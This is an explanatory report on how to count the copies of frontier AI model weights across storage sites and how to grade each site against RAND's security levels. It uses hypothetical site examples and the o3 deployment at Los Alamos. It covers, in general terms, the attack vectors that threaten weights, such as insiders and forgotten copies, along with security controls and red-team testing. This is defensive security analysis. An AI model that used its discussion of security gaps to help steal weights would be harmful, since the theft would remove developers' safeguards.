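# Measuring what share of frontier AI model weights is adequately secured across storage sites

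## Model weights, the places that hold them, and the five security levels

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. A large language model produces text by repeatedly multiplying its input by very large tables of these numbers, and nearly everything the model can do depends on their values. Companies that build the most capable models usually keep the weights secret, partly to protect an expensive product and partly because someone could use a stolen model to do serious harm. Keeping them secret is hard because a model in commercial use exists in many copies, in buildings that differ in their security and often belong to different companies. There is no settled way to measure what share of those copies is adequately protected.

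### What a thief would get

The usual argument for guarding weights above everything else starts from the fact that a model costs far more to train than to run. RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, made this argument in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report on frontier models, meaning those that match or exceed the most capable models existing when they were developed. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It used an estimate that running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At that price, GPT-4's training budget would buy about 15 trillion tokens of output.

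Someone who steals the weights therefore doesn't need the training data, the engineering or the months of computing. The thief still needs machines to run the model on and has to know its architecture, the layout of the network that the weights fit into, but might be able to work that out from the weights themselves.

Someone who steals a model can also avoid the developer's safeguards. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, distinguishes a model, which is the trained network with its architecture and weights, from the system made by building that model into a product. User monitoring and request filtering belong to the system, so a stolen model comes without them. Developers also train models to refuse certain requests, and this safeguard is in the weights, but Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on data centres and weights, that whoever holds the weights can undo that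 training. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked and could not be recovered.

Frontier model weights are large, which helps defenders and makes it possible to at least try to count the copies. RAND put frontier models in the terabytes, large enough that copying one is easier to notice or prevent than copying a document. Research know-how is much harder to protect and track. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes methods and design knowledge that reside in code, documents and people's heads, and that can pass to an outsider in one short conversation. Nobody could list every place where such knowledge is held.

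All of this applies only to closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Some developers let anyone download their weights. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, reviewed 37 families of these open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Once a developer publishes the weights, it no longer controls them, as Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. RAND therefore leaves open-weight models out, reasoning that securing particular copies of a public file has no value.

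### How one model becomes many copies

A copy here means one usable instance of a model's weights, on a disk or in the memory of running machines. A storage site is any place that holds at least one copy under one set of physical and technical controls, including a place that only runs the model. RAND names five environments in which a model needs protection: training, research, internal deployment, public deployment through an online interface, and deployment on another organisation's premises. A successful commercial model may pass through all five.

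A model's weights are first held in a training cluster, a hall of specialised chips that adjust them many thousands of times. The model is too large for one chip, so the cluster splits it across a group of them. To train faster, the cluster usually runs several such groups in parallel on different portions of the data, so several copies of the weights are in memory before training ends. Chips fail often in a run this large, so the cluster also saves checkpoints at intervals, each containing a full set of weights. An early checkpoint is of little use to a thief, but one from the last days of training may be almost as good as the finished model.

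Researchers then fine-tune the trained model (train it further on narrower data), test it, and produce compressed versions that cost less to run. Each variant is another file a thief could use. Thiergart said in May 2025 that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own machines, including laptops, though she expected developers to move them back into data centres. Staff also use the model in their own work, which requires more machines.

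The number of copies grows most when the developer opens the model to the public. A group of chips can answer only so many requests at once, so the developer adds groups, and each group must load the whole model. For example, a hypothetical model with a trillion weights of two bytes each takes up two terabytes. It needs at least eleven chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each, which in practice means two servers, since such chips commonly come eight to a server. A site that devotes 10,000 of these chips to the model can hold 625 copies in memory, plus any it keeps on disk for starting new servers. The developer may repeat this in several regions to shorten delays and to keep the service running if a building is lost.

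Few developers own enough data centres for all of that, so they rent. A host is any company or agency, other than the developer, whose premises or machines hold copies of the weights. Cloud providers are the most common hosts. Developers depend on the host even more in RAND's on-premises environment, where a separate organisation runs the model independently and controls much of its security.

RAND recommends gathering all copies of the weights onto a limited number of systems with controlled access and monitoring, and calls this a prerequisite for many other forms of security. Developers have good reason to do this for checkpoints and research copies. They can do it only to a limited extent for the copies that serve customers, since RAND assumes that common uses of these models need them online and highly available.

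### RAND's attackers and attack vectors

Whether a site is secure depends on who is trying to break in. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including people from governments, the security industry and AI companies, and used their judgements to build a security scale. To build the scale, it sorted attackers into classes, listed the ways to steal weights, and estimated which classes could carry out each one.

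The list has 38 attack vectors in nine categories. Four categories cover familiar kinds of digital intrusion: running unauthorised code, using compromised credentials, undermining the system that controls access, and bypassing it. A fifth covers attacks specific to AI, such as reconstructing a model from its answers. The remaining four are unusual access to data or networks (eavesdropping, for example), physical entry, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence, which includes bribery and extortion. Strong defences against one category do not make up for weak defences against another. RAND found evidence that attackers had used the vast majority of the 38 vectors in the real world.

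The classes are five levels of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. Each describes an operation, so a single state may mount operations of several classes. For each vector, RAND scored the chance that one operation of a given class would succeed against an ordinary technology company with basic security. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20 percent, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so 5 means more than 80 percent. Success means a real step towards stealing the weights, not necessarily the whole theft. The scores are rounded summaries of expert opinion, and the experts agreed much more about weak attackers than about states.

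One of the 38 attack vectors is additional, less secure copies of sensitive data. It scores 2 for the two weakest attacker classes, 3 for the third and 5 for both state-level classes. By comparison, finding and exploiting a single unknown software flaw scores 1 for amateurs and reaches 5 only at OC4. A less secure copy is among the few vectors that even an amateur has some chance of using, and it can expose the data even if every other copy is well secured.

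Some vectors, by contrast, are realistic only for states. In its text, RAND counts eight that score 1 for the first three classes and more than 1 for the fourth or fifth, but its table of scores shows nine. The extra one is a military takeover of the site, which scores above 1 only for OC5.

### What each security level should withstand

Each of the five security levels, SL1 to SL5, answers to one class of attacker.

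| Level | Attackers a system at this level should withstand | Rough size of one such operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | OC2: professionals making opportunistic attempts | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access |
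| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, plus infrastructure built over decades |

RAND words the higher levels more cautiously. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, with the qualifier "most" at SL2 and SL4. For SL5, RAND claims only that the system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of the operations at that level. Attackers' budgets rise tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold to OC3, tenfold to OC4 and a hundredfold to OC5, so the level numbers rank sites by security but don't measure how much more secure one site is than another.

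RAND set a benchmark for each level, listing the measures it estimated to be the minimum for a system at that level. As a main rule, it placed a measure at the lowest level whose attackers have a realistic chance (a score above 1) of succeeding with the attack it counters. The lists are cumulative. At SL2 the weights stay on servers and off personal devices, and the developer monitors copies across its network. The SL2 threat model leaves out insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks at that level. SL3 adds protection against insiders. SL4 adds confidential computing, a hardware protection that keeps data encrypted in memory and isolated from the machine's operator. At SL5 the weights are kept on a completely isolated network, except for those in production use, which make up most of the copies.

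Each security level is a claim that a given class of attacker will probably fail, while its benchmark is a list of measures that can be checked. This gap makes security harder to measure. RAND says that the benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and its experts did not agree that meeting the upper benchmarks achieves the corresponding levels. They broadly agreed on SL1 and SL2. On SL4 and SL5, some experts thought the SL3 measures would already suffice against all attackers, and others held that no system could ever be a significant hurdle for an OC5 operation. A grade of SL2 is therefore better supported than a grade of SL4.

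### What has followed since 2024

RAND has continued to build on the scale. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted it to research know-how, with 44 attack vectors and five parallel levels. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published in August 2026, turns the third level into a list of 262 controls. Another RAND study examined how nuclear, chemical and health-care regulators enforce security standards, and which of their practices could apply to AI. *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) is a more general guide that matches safeguards to each phase of an AI system's life. Outside RAND, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) based their own data-centre standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, on the top level and kept its name.

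Views have changed most on SL5. In 2024 RAND called it "currently not possible". Sella Nevo, the 2024 report's lead author, wrote in the essay *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier systems and defend them against the most capable states. RAND now says in *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) that SL5 facilities could be built today with proven technology. The two positions are closer than they sound, because the new proposal is still only a design and covers only buildings that run trained models, with limited connectivity, fixed software and tightly restricted physical access. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A developer that serves the general public could not simply move its copies of the weights into such buildings.

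People already use the scale to grade whole companies. Thiergart informally estimated in 2025 that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps doing some of SL4 and others well below. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* describes a more recent Financial Times report, which cited two unnamed people as saying that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3. Reuters could not verify the report. Even if both estimates are right, readers can't tell whether a company's grade describes its best, typical or worst site. RAND also defined the levels for a single system, and a large developer has many systems.

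### The question

What share of the copies of a given frontier model's weights is stored at sites that meet the security level that model requires?

Measuring the share of model weights that is adequately secured requires an inventory of all known copies, with their sites, hosts and dates. Each site needs a security level, and each model needs an adequate level, the lowest that counts as sufficient for it. A rule then combines the site grades into one figure, the coverage share. No developer appears to have published such a figure, and no rule for computing it is generally accepted. The result depends on the inventory being complete, because a forgotten copy gets no grade and so doesn't lower the coverage share, however poorly it is secured.

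## Counting the copies and the sites that hold them

The inventory gives the denominator of the coverage share. Suppose a developer searches its systems and finds one finished model, forty checkpoints from the training run, a compressed version in a researcher's folder and an encrypted backup in another state. That could be 43 copies or only two or three, depending on the counting rules.

No generally accepted rules exist for counting copies and sites, so this section proposes its own. They all follow from one test, which is whether a thief who took everything at a given place, and had suitable chips, could run the model or something nearly as capable. If so, the place holds at least one copy.

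### What counts as a copy

A finished model on a disk and a backup both pass this test. Backups are easy to forget because nobody uses them day to day, but RAND's table of controls for model weights includes a recommendation to back up the weights regularly and keep the backups in secure locations. A developer that follows this advice ends up with more copies and probably more sites. Storage systems also duplicate files internally in case a disk fails. The developer often can't see those duplicates, so it makes sense to count the file once per site.

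Deciding which checkpoints to count is harder, because they improve gradually during training and there is no natural point at which they become worth stealing. A workable rule is to count a checkpoint if it has the abilities that made the finished model worth protecting. If the worry is the model's skill at finding software flaws, for example, the developer can test a handful of checkpoints for that skill and count every one saved after it appears. A developer that doesn't want to run the tests can count every checkpoint, or delete the ones it doesn't need.

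A fine-tuned version counts as a copy, since it keeps nearly everything the original model learned. Some developers instead train an adapter, a small add-on file, and leave the original weights unchanged. An adapter doesn't count as a copy, because it is useless without the original.

Compressed versions count if they are still nearly as capable, and they may be more attractive to a thief than the original. The hypothetical trillion-weight model from the previous section would shrink from two terabytes to half a terabyte if each weight were stored in half a byte instead of two bytes. A thief could then copy it faster and fit it in the memory of three chips instead of eleven. Distillation, by contrast, produces a new set of weights, because the developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one's answers. A distilled model therefore belongs on the inventory as a separate model with its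 own adequate level.

When a running model is split across chips, the group of chips that together holds a full set of weights counts as one copy, because one chip's part is useless alone. The parts are usually in one building because the chips must exchange data quickly. If a developer split a stored file across separate sites, no single site would hold a copy. The inventory should still record where the parts are, since a thief might collect them.

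Copies in memory are as real as copies on disk, but they disappear when the machines shut down, and their number changes with demand. They can also make up most of the total, since a site running 625 copies for customers might have only a few files on disk. A count is clearer if it lists stored and in-memory copies separately and gives the in-memory number as an average or a peak over a stated period.

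An encrypted file counts as a copy only if its key is within reach. A file stored at the same site as its key counts, because a thief who took everything there would have both. If the key is elsewhere under separate control, the file doesn't count, but it should go on a second list, because one leaked key could make many files usable at once. A developer could also abuse this exemption to shorten its inventory. A file whose key no longer exists anywhere can come off both lists. Permanently destroying a key takes some care, since organisations often keep a spare way to recover keys in an emergency. RAND's SL5 benchmark includes a policy that forbids keeping one.

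A retired model stays on the inventory until the developer deletes its weights or they become public. Ending customer access clears the weights from the memory of the machines that served the model, but the stored files and backups remain. The model might need less protection once better ones are freely available, which would lower the level of security that counts as adequate for it but wouldn't change the number of copies.

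### Where one site ends and another begins

A site is a place under one set of controls, so a single address can contain more than one site. For example, a developer's campus may have a guarded hall for training and an ordinary office building where researchers test models on local servers. These count as two sites because their controls differ.

Sites are harder to count when the developer rents cloud capacity, because providers sell it by region and a region can contain several data centres. The provider owns the buildings and sets the physical controls, while the developer configures much of the software. The developer may not know which building holds its copies, and then has to treat the region as one site, with the provider as host, unless the provider can say how the buildings differ. Whether the provider's own staff should be treated as a threat is disputed, but this affects the site's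 grade and not the count.

In a colocation centre, several companies rent racks in the same building and share its power, cooling and network connections. According to an article quoted by Drudge Retort, a news aggregator, colocation centres make up more than 90 percent of the world's public data centres but only about a fifth of global computing capacity. If these second-hand figures are roughly right, colocation would matter far more in a count of sites than in a count weighted by computing power.

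The main risk described in the article is that an American company could be training its best models within inches of a Chinese tenant's machines. According to the article, short-term local contractors also often do the maintenance. For the inventory, the site is the tenant's own locked area, because the tenant's controls begin there. The building's operator is a host even if its staff never touch the tenant's machines, because it controls who enters the building. Two developers renting in the same building have two sites that share a weakness.

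Governments also hold copies, sometimes on networks with no connection to the internet, and private companies may run the machines there too. Constantin (2026), in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*, describes a plan by CoreWeave, which rents out computing for AI, and Leidos, a defence contractor, to run CoreWeave's cloud inside data centres accredited for highly classified intelligence work. A closed model on that service would involve its developer, at least one private host and a government customer. An inventory that recorded only "government" would leave out the companies operating the machines.

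Outside evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards, often don't need a copy of the weights because they can run their tests through an online interface. In an October 2023 statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI said it gave outside parties access to its most capable models through an interface to keep the weights under control. An evaluator's premises count as a site only if the developer sends the weights there.

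### The o3 weights at Los Alamos

One transfer of a closed model to an outside site is fairly well documented. In January 2025, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories* that it would work with Microsoft to put one of its o-series reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. On 28 August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado was running OpenAI's o3 and had moved to a classified network earlier in the year. NNSA (2025), the federal agency responsible for the laboratory's weapons work, published a version of the announcement that mentions only an o-series model.

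Neither announcement explains how the weights got there. Joshua Keating, who visited the laboratory in January 2026, wrote in Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* that OpenAI brought the weights to Los Alamos in May 2025 in locked metal briefcases, with armed security. That date fits the spring issue of the laboratory's magazine, *The knowledge issue* (2026), which says that OpenAI models began running on Venado "about a year ago".

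An inventory entry based on these sources would list o3 as the model, Los Alamos as the host, Venado as the site, May 2025 as the arrival date and "at least one" as the number of copies. Venado has 2,560 chips of the type that runs the model, so it may well hold several copies in memory, but the announcements don't include a count.

Researchers at two other weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, also use Venado. They send it questions and receive answers, so their laboratories don't become storage sites. *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model*, from Homeland Security News Wire, describes a prototype model that the three laboratories built together, which does put a copy at each of them. Each laboratory trains on its own secret data. After every round, software exchanges the updated weights and averages them into a single set for the next round. The prototype is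 not a frontier model, but a frontier developer that trained across several campuses this way would have a full set of weights at every campus from the start.

The date Venado changed networks is uncertain. Los Alamos National Laboratory says only that it happened "earlier this year", while Vox puts it in August and says that scientists used the system for general research before then. If Vox has the order right, the o3 weights spent about three months under one set of controls and then came under another without leaving the building. Under the definition of a site, this counts as two sites, so the inventory would need a dated entry for each, and a grade given in June would no longer apply in September.

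### What is public about hosting in 2026

A developer's largest data centres are its easiest sites to identify from outside, because they have known addresses and need too much electricity and cooling water to be kept secret. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* reports on a study from the University of Maryland and Sandia that estimated the power, water and floor space of eleven frontier AI data centres in the United States and China. One of them, Project Rainier, an Anthropic and Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors and draws an estimated 751 megawatts. An OpenAI and Oracle site in Abilene, Texas, draws about 295 megawatts.

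These figures describe buildings and don't show which models' weights are inside or how many copies there are. As a rough estimate, if New Carlisle had 471,000 chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each, all serving the hypothetical trillion-weight model in groups of sixteen, it could hold more than 29,000 copies. The number could be far lower, because some of the chips may be training models and "equivalent" measures computing power, which is a poor guide to memory. Still, one campus of this size could hold more copies of a model than all the model's other sites combined, while counting as only one site.

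Smaller sites are much harder to detect. Two servers in a rented cloud region are enough for the hypothetical model, and nothing about the building would reveal them. A cloud provider's list of regions that offer a model is a useful clue, but the provider may route requests to another region. Outsiders therefore know most about the largest sites, which may not be the least secure.

Hosts change as well. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI said in October 2023 that it distributed the weights of its proprietary and unreleased models only to Microsoft. Less than two years later, the o3 weights were at Los Alamos. A developer might also have to load its model somewhere else within hours if an attack disrupts the data centres it uses to serve customers. Help Net Security reports that Iran targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026 and that debris from a drone damaged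 a third in Bahrain, causing outages in the region.

None of these sources gives the number of sites or hosts for any one closed model. A reader can identify some hosts and some very large buildings, and can sometimes link a model to a particular place, as with o3. A full count, which is needed as the denominator for the secured share, requires the developer's own records.

### How developers can find copies

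RAND's table of controls recommends a central inventory of production models, those in regular use. This is a good start, but it leaves out research versions, checkpoints and old backups. A developer can look for these in three ways.

| Method | How it works | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Storage scan | Software searches disks and cloud storage for files that look like model weights | Copies in memory, on disconnected machines or in accounts the scan can't open |
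| Key-release log | The service that hands out decryption keys records every machine that receives one | Copies that nobody encrypted, and copies made after a machine decrypted the weights |
| Deployment records | The software that assigns models to machines records where it loaded each one | Backups, research copies and anything an engineer started by hand |

A storage scan can find exact copies of a model's weights by their hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. RAND recommends hashes for checking that nobody has altered the weights. But changing even one number in a file changes its hash, so a scan that relied on hashes alone would miss every fine-tuned or compressed version, as well as an identical model saved in another format. The scan therefore also has to check size and structure. Terabyte-sized files are rare in most offices, but developers often store a large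 model as many smaller files, and the scan has to identify which ones belong together. If the files are encrypted, the scan can check only their size.

All three methods would probably miss the copy at Los Alamos. Vox describes the laboratory's computers as a closed system with no connection to the wider internet, so OpenAI couldn't scan them over a network or watch them request a key. OpenAI would know about this copy only because someone recorded or remembered the handover. The same is true of any weights that leave on physical media.

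Most copies are probably forgotten for more ordinary reasons, such as a researcher changing jobs without anyone taking over the folder, or a partner keeping the files after a contract ends. These copies tend to be hard to find and poorly protected because nobody keeps track of them. *Picking AI's brain*, the law firm Hogan Lovells' summary of the RAND attack vectors, attributes the danger of additional copies to a lack of monitoring and proper oversight. The copies a developer misses may therefore be less secure than the ones it finds.

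### Estimating how many copies the searches missed

A developer can estimate how many copies of its model weights exist by comparing two scans. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count animals they can't see all at once. They catch some fish in a lake, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch and see how many are already marked. If most are, the first catch must have included most of the fish in the lake.

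Suppose the first scan finds 180 copies and the second finds 150, and that 135 copies appear in both. The second scan found 135 of the 180 copies that the first had found, or 75 percent. If it also found 75 percent of all the copies that exist, then its 150 finds imply a total of 150 ÷ 0.75 = 200. The general formula gives the same answer:

estimated total = (first scan × second scan) ÷ found by both = (180 × 150) ÷ 135 = 200

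Together the scans found 180 + 150 − 135 = 195 different copies, so about five copies appeared in neither. The usual formula gives this estimate a standard error of about 2.7 copies, so the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about ten.

The calculation depends on three conditions. Copies must not appear or disappear between the scans, so the method suits stored files better than copies in memory. The developer must also be able to tell when two finds are the same copy, which requires an exact location as well as a hash. The most difficult condition is independence, meaning that a copy the first scan misses must be no more likely than any other to be missed by the second.

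In practice, the estimate will often be too low. If 40 more copies are on a partner's machines, where neither scan has permission to look, the scans still find 180 and 150 copies, with 135 in common, and the formula still gives 200. The true total is 240, so the scans have missed 45 copies instead of five. The developer couldn't detect the error from the results, because the formula can only estimate copies that each scan had some chance of finding.

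The estimate is also too low when some copies are harder to find than others. Suppose a developer has 100 copies in well-kept storage, where each of two scans finds 90 percent, and 100 in neglected storage, where each finds 30 percent. Even if the scans are independent within each group, each finds 90 + 30 = 120 copies, and 81 + 9 = 90 appear in both. The formula gives 120 × 120 ÷ 90 = 160, when the true total is 200. Together the scans find 150 copies, so the developer would conclude that 10 are missing when 50 are.

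Making a separate estimate for each kind of storage partly fixes this second problem. The estimates are 90 × 90 ÷ 81 = 100 for the well-kept group and 30 × 30 ÷ 9 = 100 for the neglected group, which add up to the correct 200. This works only if the developer knows which storage is neglected, and in real use the second estimate would be unreliable because it is based on just nine copies in common.

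Two very different methods are less likely to both miss a copy for the same reason, but they still have to search for the same things. A storage scan and a set of deployment records might hardly overlap simply because one lists files and the other lists running machines. The formula estimates more missing copies when the overlap is smaller, so its total would be much too high.

Scanning cannot reveal copies like the 40 on the partner's machines. To find those, the developer has to check its contracts and handover records and ask every past and present host which copies it still has.

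## Grading the security of one site

After listing the sites that hold a model's weights, a developer has to grade each one. An assessor can check whether a door locks, who can open a file and which programs a server will run. The assessor then has to infer the site's security level from those details, because inspection alone doesn't show which attackers the site would withstand.

The most detailed public list of security controls appears to be for SL3, the level meant to stop criminal groups and insiders. RAND's August 2026 report on SL3 lists 262 controls against 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND's 2024 list had 38 vectors, but several are realistic only for states, so a shorter list makes sense at this level. RAND designed the controls to be introduced in stages over six to twelve months.

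That timetable probably describes what is technically possible for a company that makes security a priority. In the press release for its first report, RAND (2024) named several urgent measures, such as storing the weights on fewer systems and giving fewer people access to them. It judged all of these feasible within a year, although none was in wide use. More than two years later, the Financial Times report described by Daily Sabah still put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3.

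### From a requirement to evidence

A control is a specific safeguard, written so that someone can check whether it is in place. RAND adapted its 262 controls from SP 800-53, a large catalogue from NIST, the US standards agency. MITRE, a non-profit that advises US federal agencies, notes in its guidance on AI-enabled systems that these agencies generally secure their systems with controls from this catalogue. The catalogue has to suit organisations as different as tax offices and weapons laboratories, so many entries contain blanks for each organisation to fill in. An overlay is a document that fills in these blanks for one purpose and adds guidance.

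Thiergart and colleagues wrote their SL5 draft as an overlay and printed the catalogue's text beside their additions, so a control is easy to follow from start to finish. The three controls below come from that draft, and the checks suggested for each are only examples.

Dual authorization means that two people must approve certain actions. The catalogue leaves the actions blank, so a company could write in "deleting a customer account" and meet the control without protecting any weights. Thiergart and colleagues tell organisations to apply it to operations involving protected models or their keys, and require at least one of the two people to have the highest level of vetting. They also want technical enforcement, for example by splitting a key so that neither person can use it alone. An assessor could read the list of actions, look up the approvals for recent exports of weights, and ask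 one engineer to try an export alone, which should fail. The assessor could also check who runs the approval software, because someone who can change its settings might be able to act as both people.

Another control requires the organisation to list approved programs, block all others and review the list at a set interval. The draft applies this control to "weight enclaves", isolated areas for the machines that have direct access to protected weights. Staff must test and digitally sign all code before it enters an enclave, and nobody may write and run code there interactively. An assessor could check whether the site enforces its list by putting a harmless unsigned program on one of the machines and trying to start it.

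The AI chips can provide some evidence of a site's security. A control on device identity requires the chips in an enclave to authenticate each other before they exchange data. The draft also requires them to support attestation, a chip's signed statement about its hardware and the software it is running. The chip takes measurements as it starts up and signs them with a key held in its hardware. A developer can check the signature remotely and compare the measurements with the approved values, which is useful for sites that are hard to visit. Attestation doesn't show how well the site is guarded.

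### Three rules for scoring

An assessment records whether a site meets, partly meets or doesn't meet each control on a long list. Turning these results into a grade requires a rule.

The strictest rule requires every control. RAND's 2024 benchmarks are cumulative, so a site with every SL3 measure but no multifactor authentication, which is on the SL1 list, would not even reach SL1. Attackers look for exactly this kind of gap, but the rule gives a site lacking one minor document the same grade as a site lacking a hundred safeguards. Applying the rule mechanically also goes further than RAND, which doesn't present its benchmarks as a compliance regime.

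A percentage rule scores a site by the share of controls it meets. Managers like the score because it shows progress. However, it treats every control as equally valuable, and a company can raise it by doing the easy controls first or by declaring some controls irrelevant. For example, a site that meets 240 of 262 controls scores 92 percent. Labeling 12 of the missing controls "not applicable" raises the score to 96 percent (240 of 250) without making the site more secure.

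A checklist is more informative if it gives partial credit. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) scores each control from 0 to 3. For weight encryption, a site gets 0 for unencrypted weights, 1 for ad hoc encryption, 2 for encrypting only stored files, and 3 for encrypting the weights end to end with keys in a dedicated hardware device. Adding up the scores can overstate a site's security, because a site that encrypts only stored files earns two thirds of the marks for this control even if nearly all its copies of the weights are in the memory of running machines.

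The last rule is to ignore the list and grade the site on whether a skilled team hired to attack it can get the weights out. Such tests are already part of RAND's SL3 benchmark, which calls for an elite outside team with substantial funding, access to the system's design and code, and a mandate to test insider threats. The site has clearly failed if the team succeeds, but a failed attack is weaker evidence that the site is secure, because the team may just have run out of time or luck.

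One failed attack is weak evidence that a site is secure. Suppose a site deserves its level if an attack has less than a 20 percent chance of success, the ceiling for RAND's lowest feasibility score. A site at that limit would survive a single attack 80 percent of the time, but would survive fourteen independent attacks only 0.8¹⁴ = 4.4 percent of the time. It therefore takes about fourteen failed attacks in a row to support the claim that a site deserves its level with the usual 95 percent confidence. One operation by the attackers that SL3 is meant to stop can cost up to $1 million, so testing one site could cost as much as $14 million. The attacks also wouldn't be independent, since the defenders learn from each one. At SL5, a single operation can cost $1 billion, so nobody could run the test at full strength even once.

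A common specification for tests of this quality would help. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders from industry, government and other fields, who ranked writing such a specification as the second most cost-effective step in AI security. Several of the authors work for Irregular, which sells audits and red-teaming (test attacks of this kind), and Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews. The paper discloses this conflict of interest and was independently reviewed, but the conflict is still a reason to treat the exact ranking with some caution.

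### A site that meets 250 of 262 controls

Suppose a site meets 250 of the 262 controls, or 95 percent. Eleven of the missing controls concern records and training schedules. The twelfth, which RAND's 2024 benchmark lists for SL3, is that authorised users should reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. Engineers who debug the model can open the files directly, so a disgruntled engineer could copy them without having to defeat the other 250 controls.

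The other controls may still prevent the theft. If the site blocks large outgoing transfers and searches people for storage devices, the engineer has no way to take the copy home. RAND's benchmark requires two independent security layers at SL3, which gives some protection against a gap like this one. An assessor therefore has to check whether every route to the weights still has a working defence, which can't be determined from the 95 percent figure.

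Giving important controls more weight may not help much. If the copy-resistant software counts ten times as much as any other control, the total becomes 261 + 10 = 271 points, and the site still scores 250 ÷ 271 = 92 percent.

Sorting the controls by the attack vector they counter is more useful than calculating the percentage in place, because sites with the same percentage can have different gaps. If each control countered only one vector (in practice, many would counter several), 262 controls and 31 vectors would give about 8.5 controls per vector. Twelve missing controls could leave one vector with no defence, or they could remove one control from each of twelve vectors and leave seven or eight against each.

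The table compares this site with two other hypothetical ones.

| Site | Every control required | Percentage of controls | Test attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: meets 250 controls but lets engineers open the weight files | Below SL3 | 95% | Team acting as an insider gets the weights out |
| B: meets 235 controls and lacks only paperwork | Below SL3 | 90% | Team fails |
| C: meets all 262, but the assessor overlooked an old administrator account | SL3 | 100% | Team uses the account and gets the weights out |

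Site B has the lowest percentage even though it is probably the safest of the three. The strict rule gives A and B the same grade, and it passes C because the result depends on how thorough the assessor was. A single test attack grades all three correctly here, but a less skilled team might also have missed the old account.

A sensible grade would combine the strict rule with the test. A site would get SL3 only if it met every control or had a substitute that an independent assessor accepted, and only if it had also repaired every weakness that a test attack exposed. Site A would need the copy-resistant software or an equally good substitute. Site B would have to finish its paperwork. Site C would lose its grade until it closed the account and passed another test.

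The percentage is still worth recording as a measure of progress towards the next level. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official, told the Financial Times that Anthropic and OpenAI are "not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). Her remark doesn't show how many controls the companies lack, or whether any of the missing ones leaves a route open for attackers.

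### Who is responsible at a rented site

A developer that rents a site can't meet all the controls itself. RAND's benchmarks require guards and visitor logs at SL2, and at SL3 they add frequent sweeps for intruders and unauthorised devices. In a cloud provider's building, only the provider can arrange these, and the developer has to rely on the provider's evidence. The usual division looks roughly like this:

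| Control | Developer's own site | Rented cloud | Partner's premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards, visitor logs and sweeps | Developer | Cloud provider | Partner |
| Chips and their built-in software | Developer, within what chip makers offer | Cloud provider, within what chip makers offer | Partner or its supplier |
| Keys and permission to read the weights | Developer | Developer, if the provider can't reach the keys | Partner, unless the hardware or contract keeps them with the developer |
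| Vetting of staff | Developer | Each company for its own staff | Mostly the partner |

Security gaps tend to form where two companies share responsibility for a control. Suppose a disk fails in a rented data centre and the provider's technician removes it. The developer assumes that the provider destroys old disks, while the provider assumes that the developer encrypted the data. Both companies can complete their checklists and still let the disk be thrown away with readable weights on it. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the think tank IAPS that drew on 21 security experts, lists weaknesses whose defence is spread across several vendors and providers among the most urgent to fix.

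Overlays can hide the same problem. In an outline for one of its AI overlays, NIST (2026) explains that the overlay may include an addition to a control without the control itself, because NIST assumes the organisation's underlying IT system already has the basic version. At a rented site, much of that system belongs to someone else, so the assessor has to confirm with the host that the basic control exists. One cautious approach is to record a responsible company and a piece of evidence for each control, and to count a control as missing unless it has both.

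Some controls, such as a developer's programme against insider threats, are company-wide, so an assessor can check them once and apply the result to all the developer's own sites. The developer's programme doesn't cover a cloud provider's technicians, however, so the assessor also needs evidence about the provider's programme when grading a rented site.

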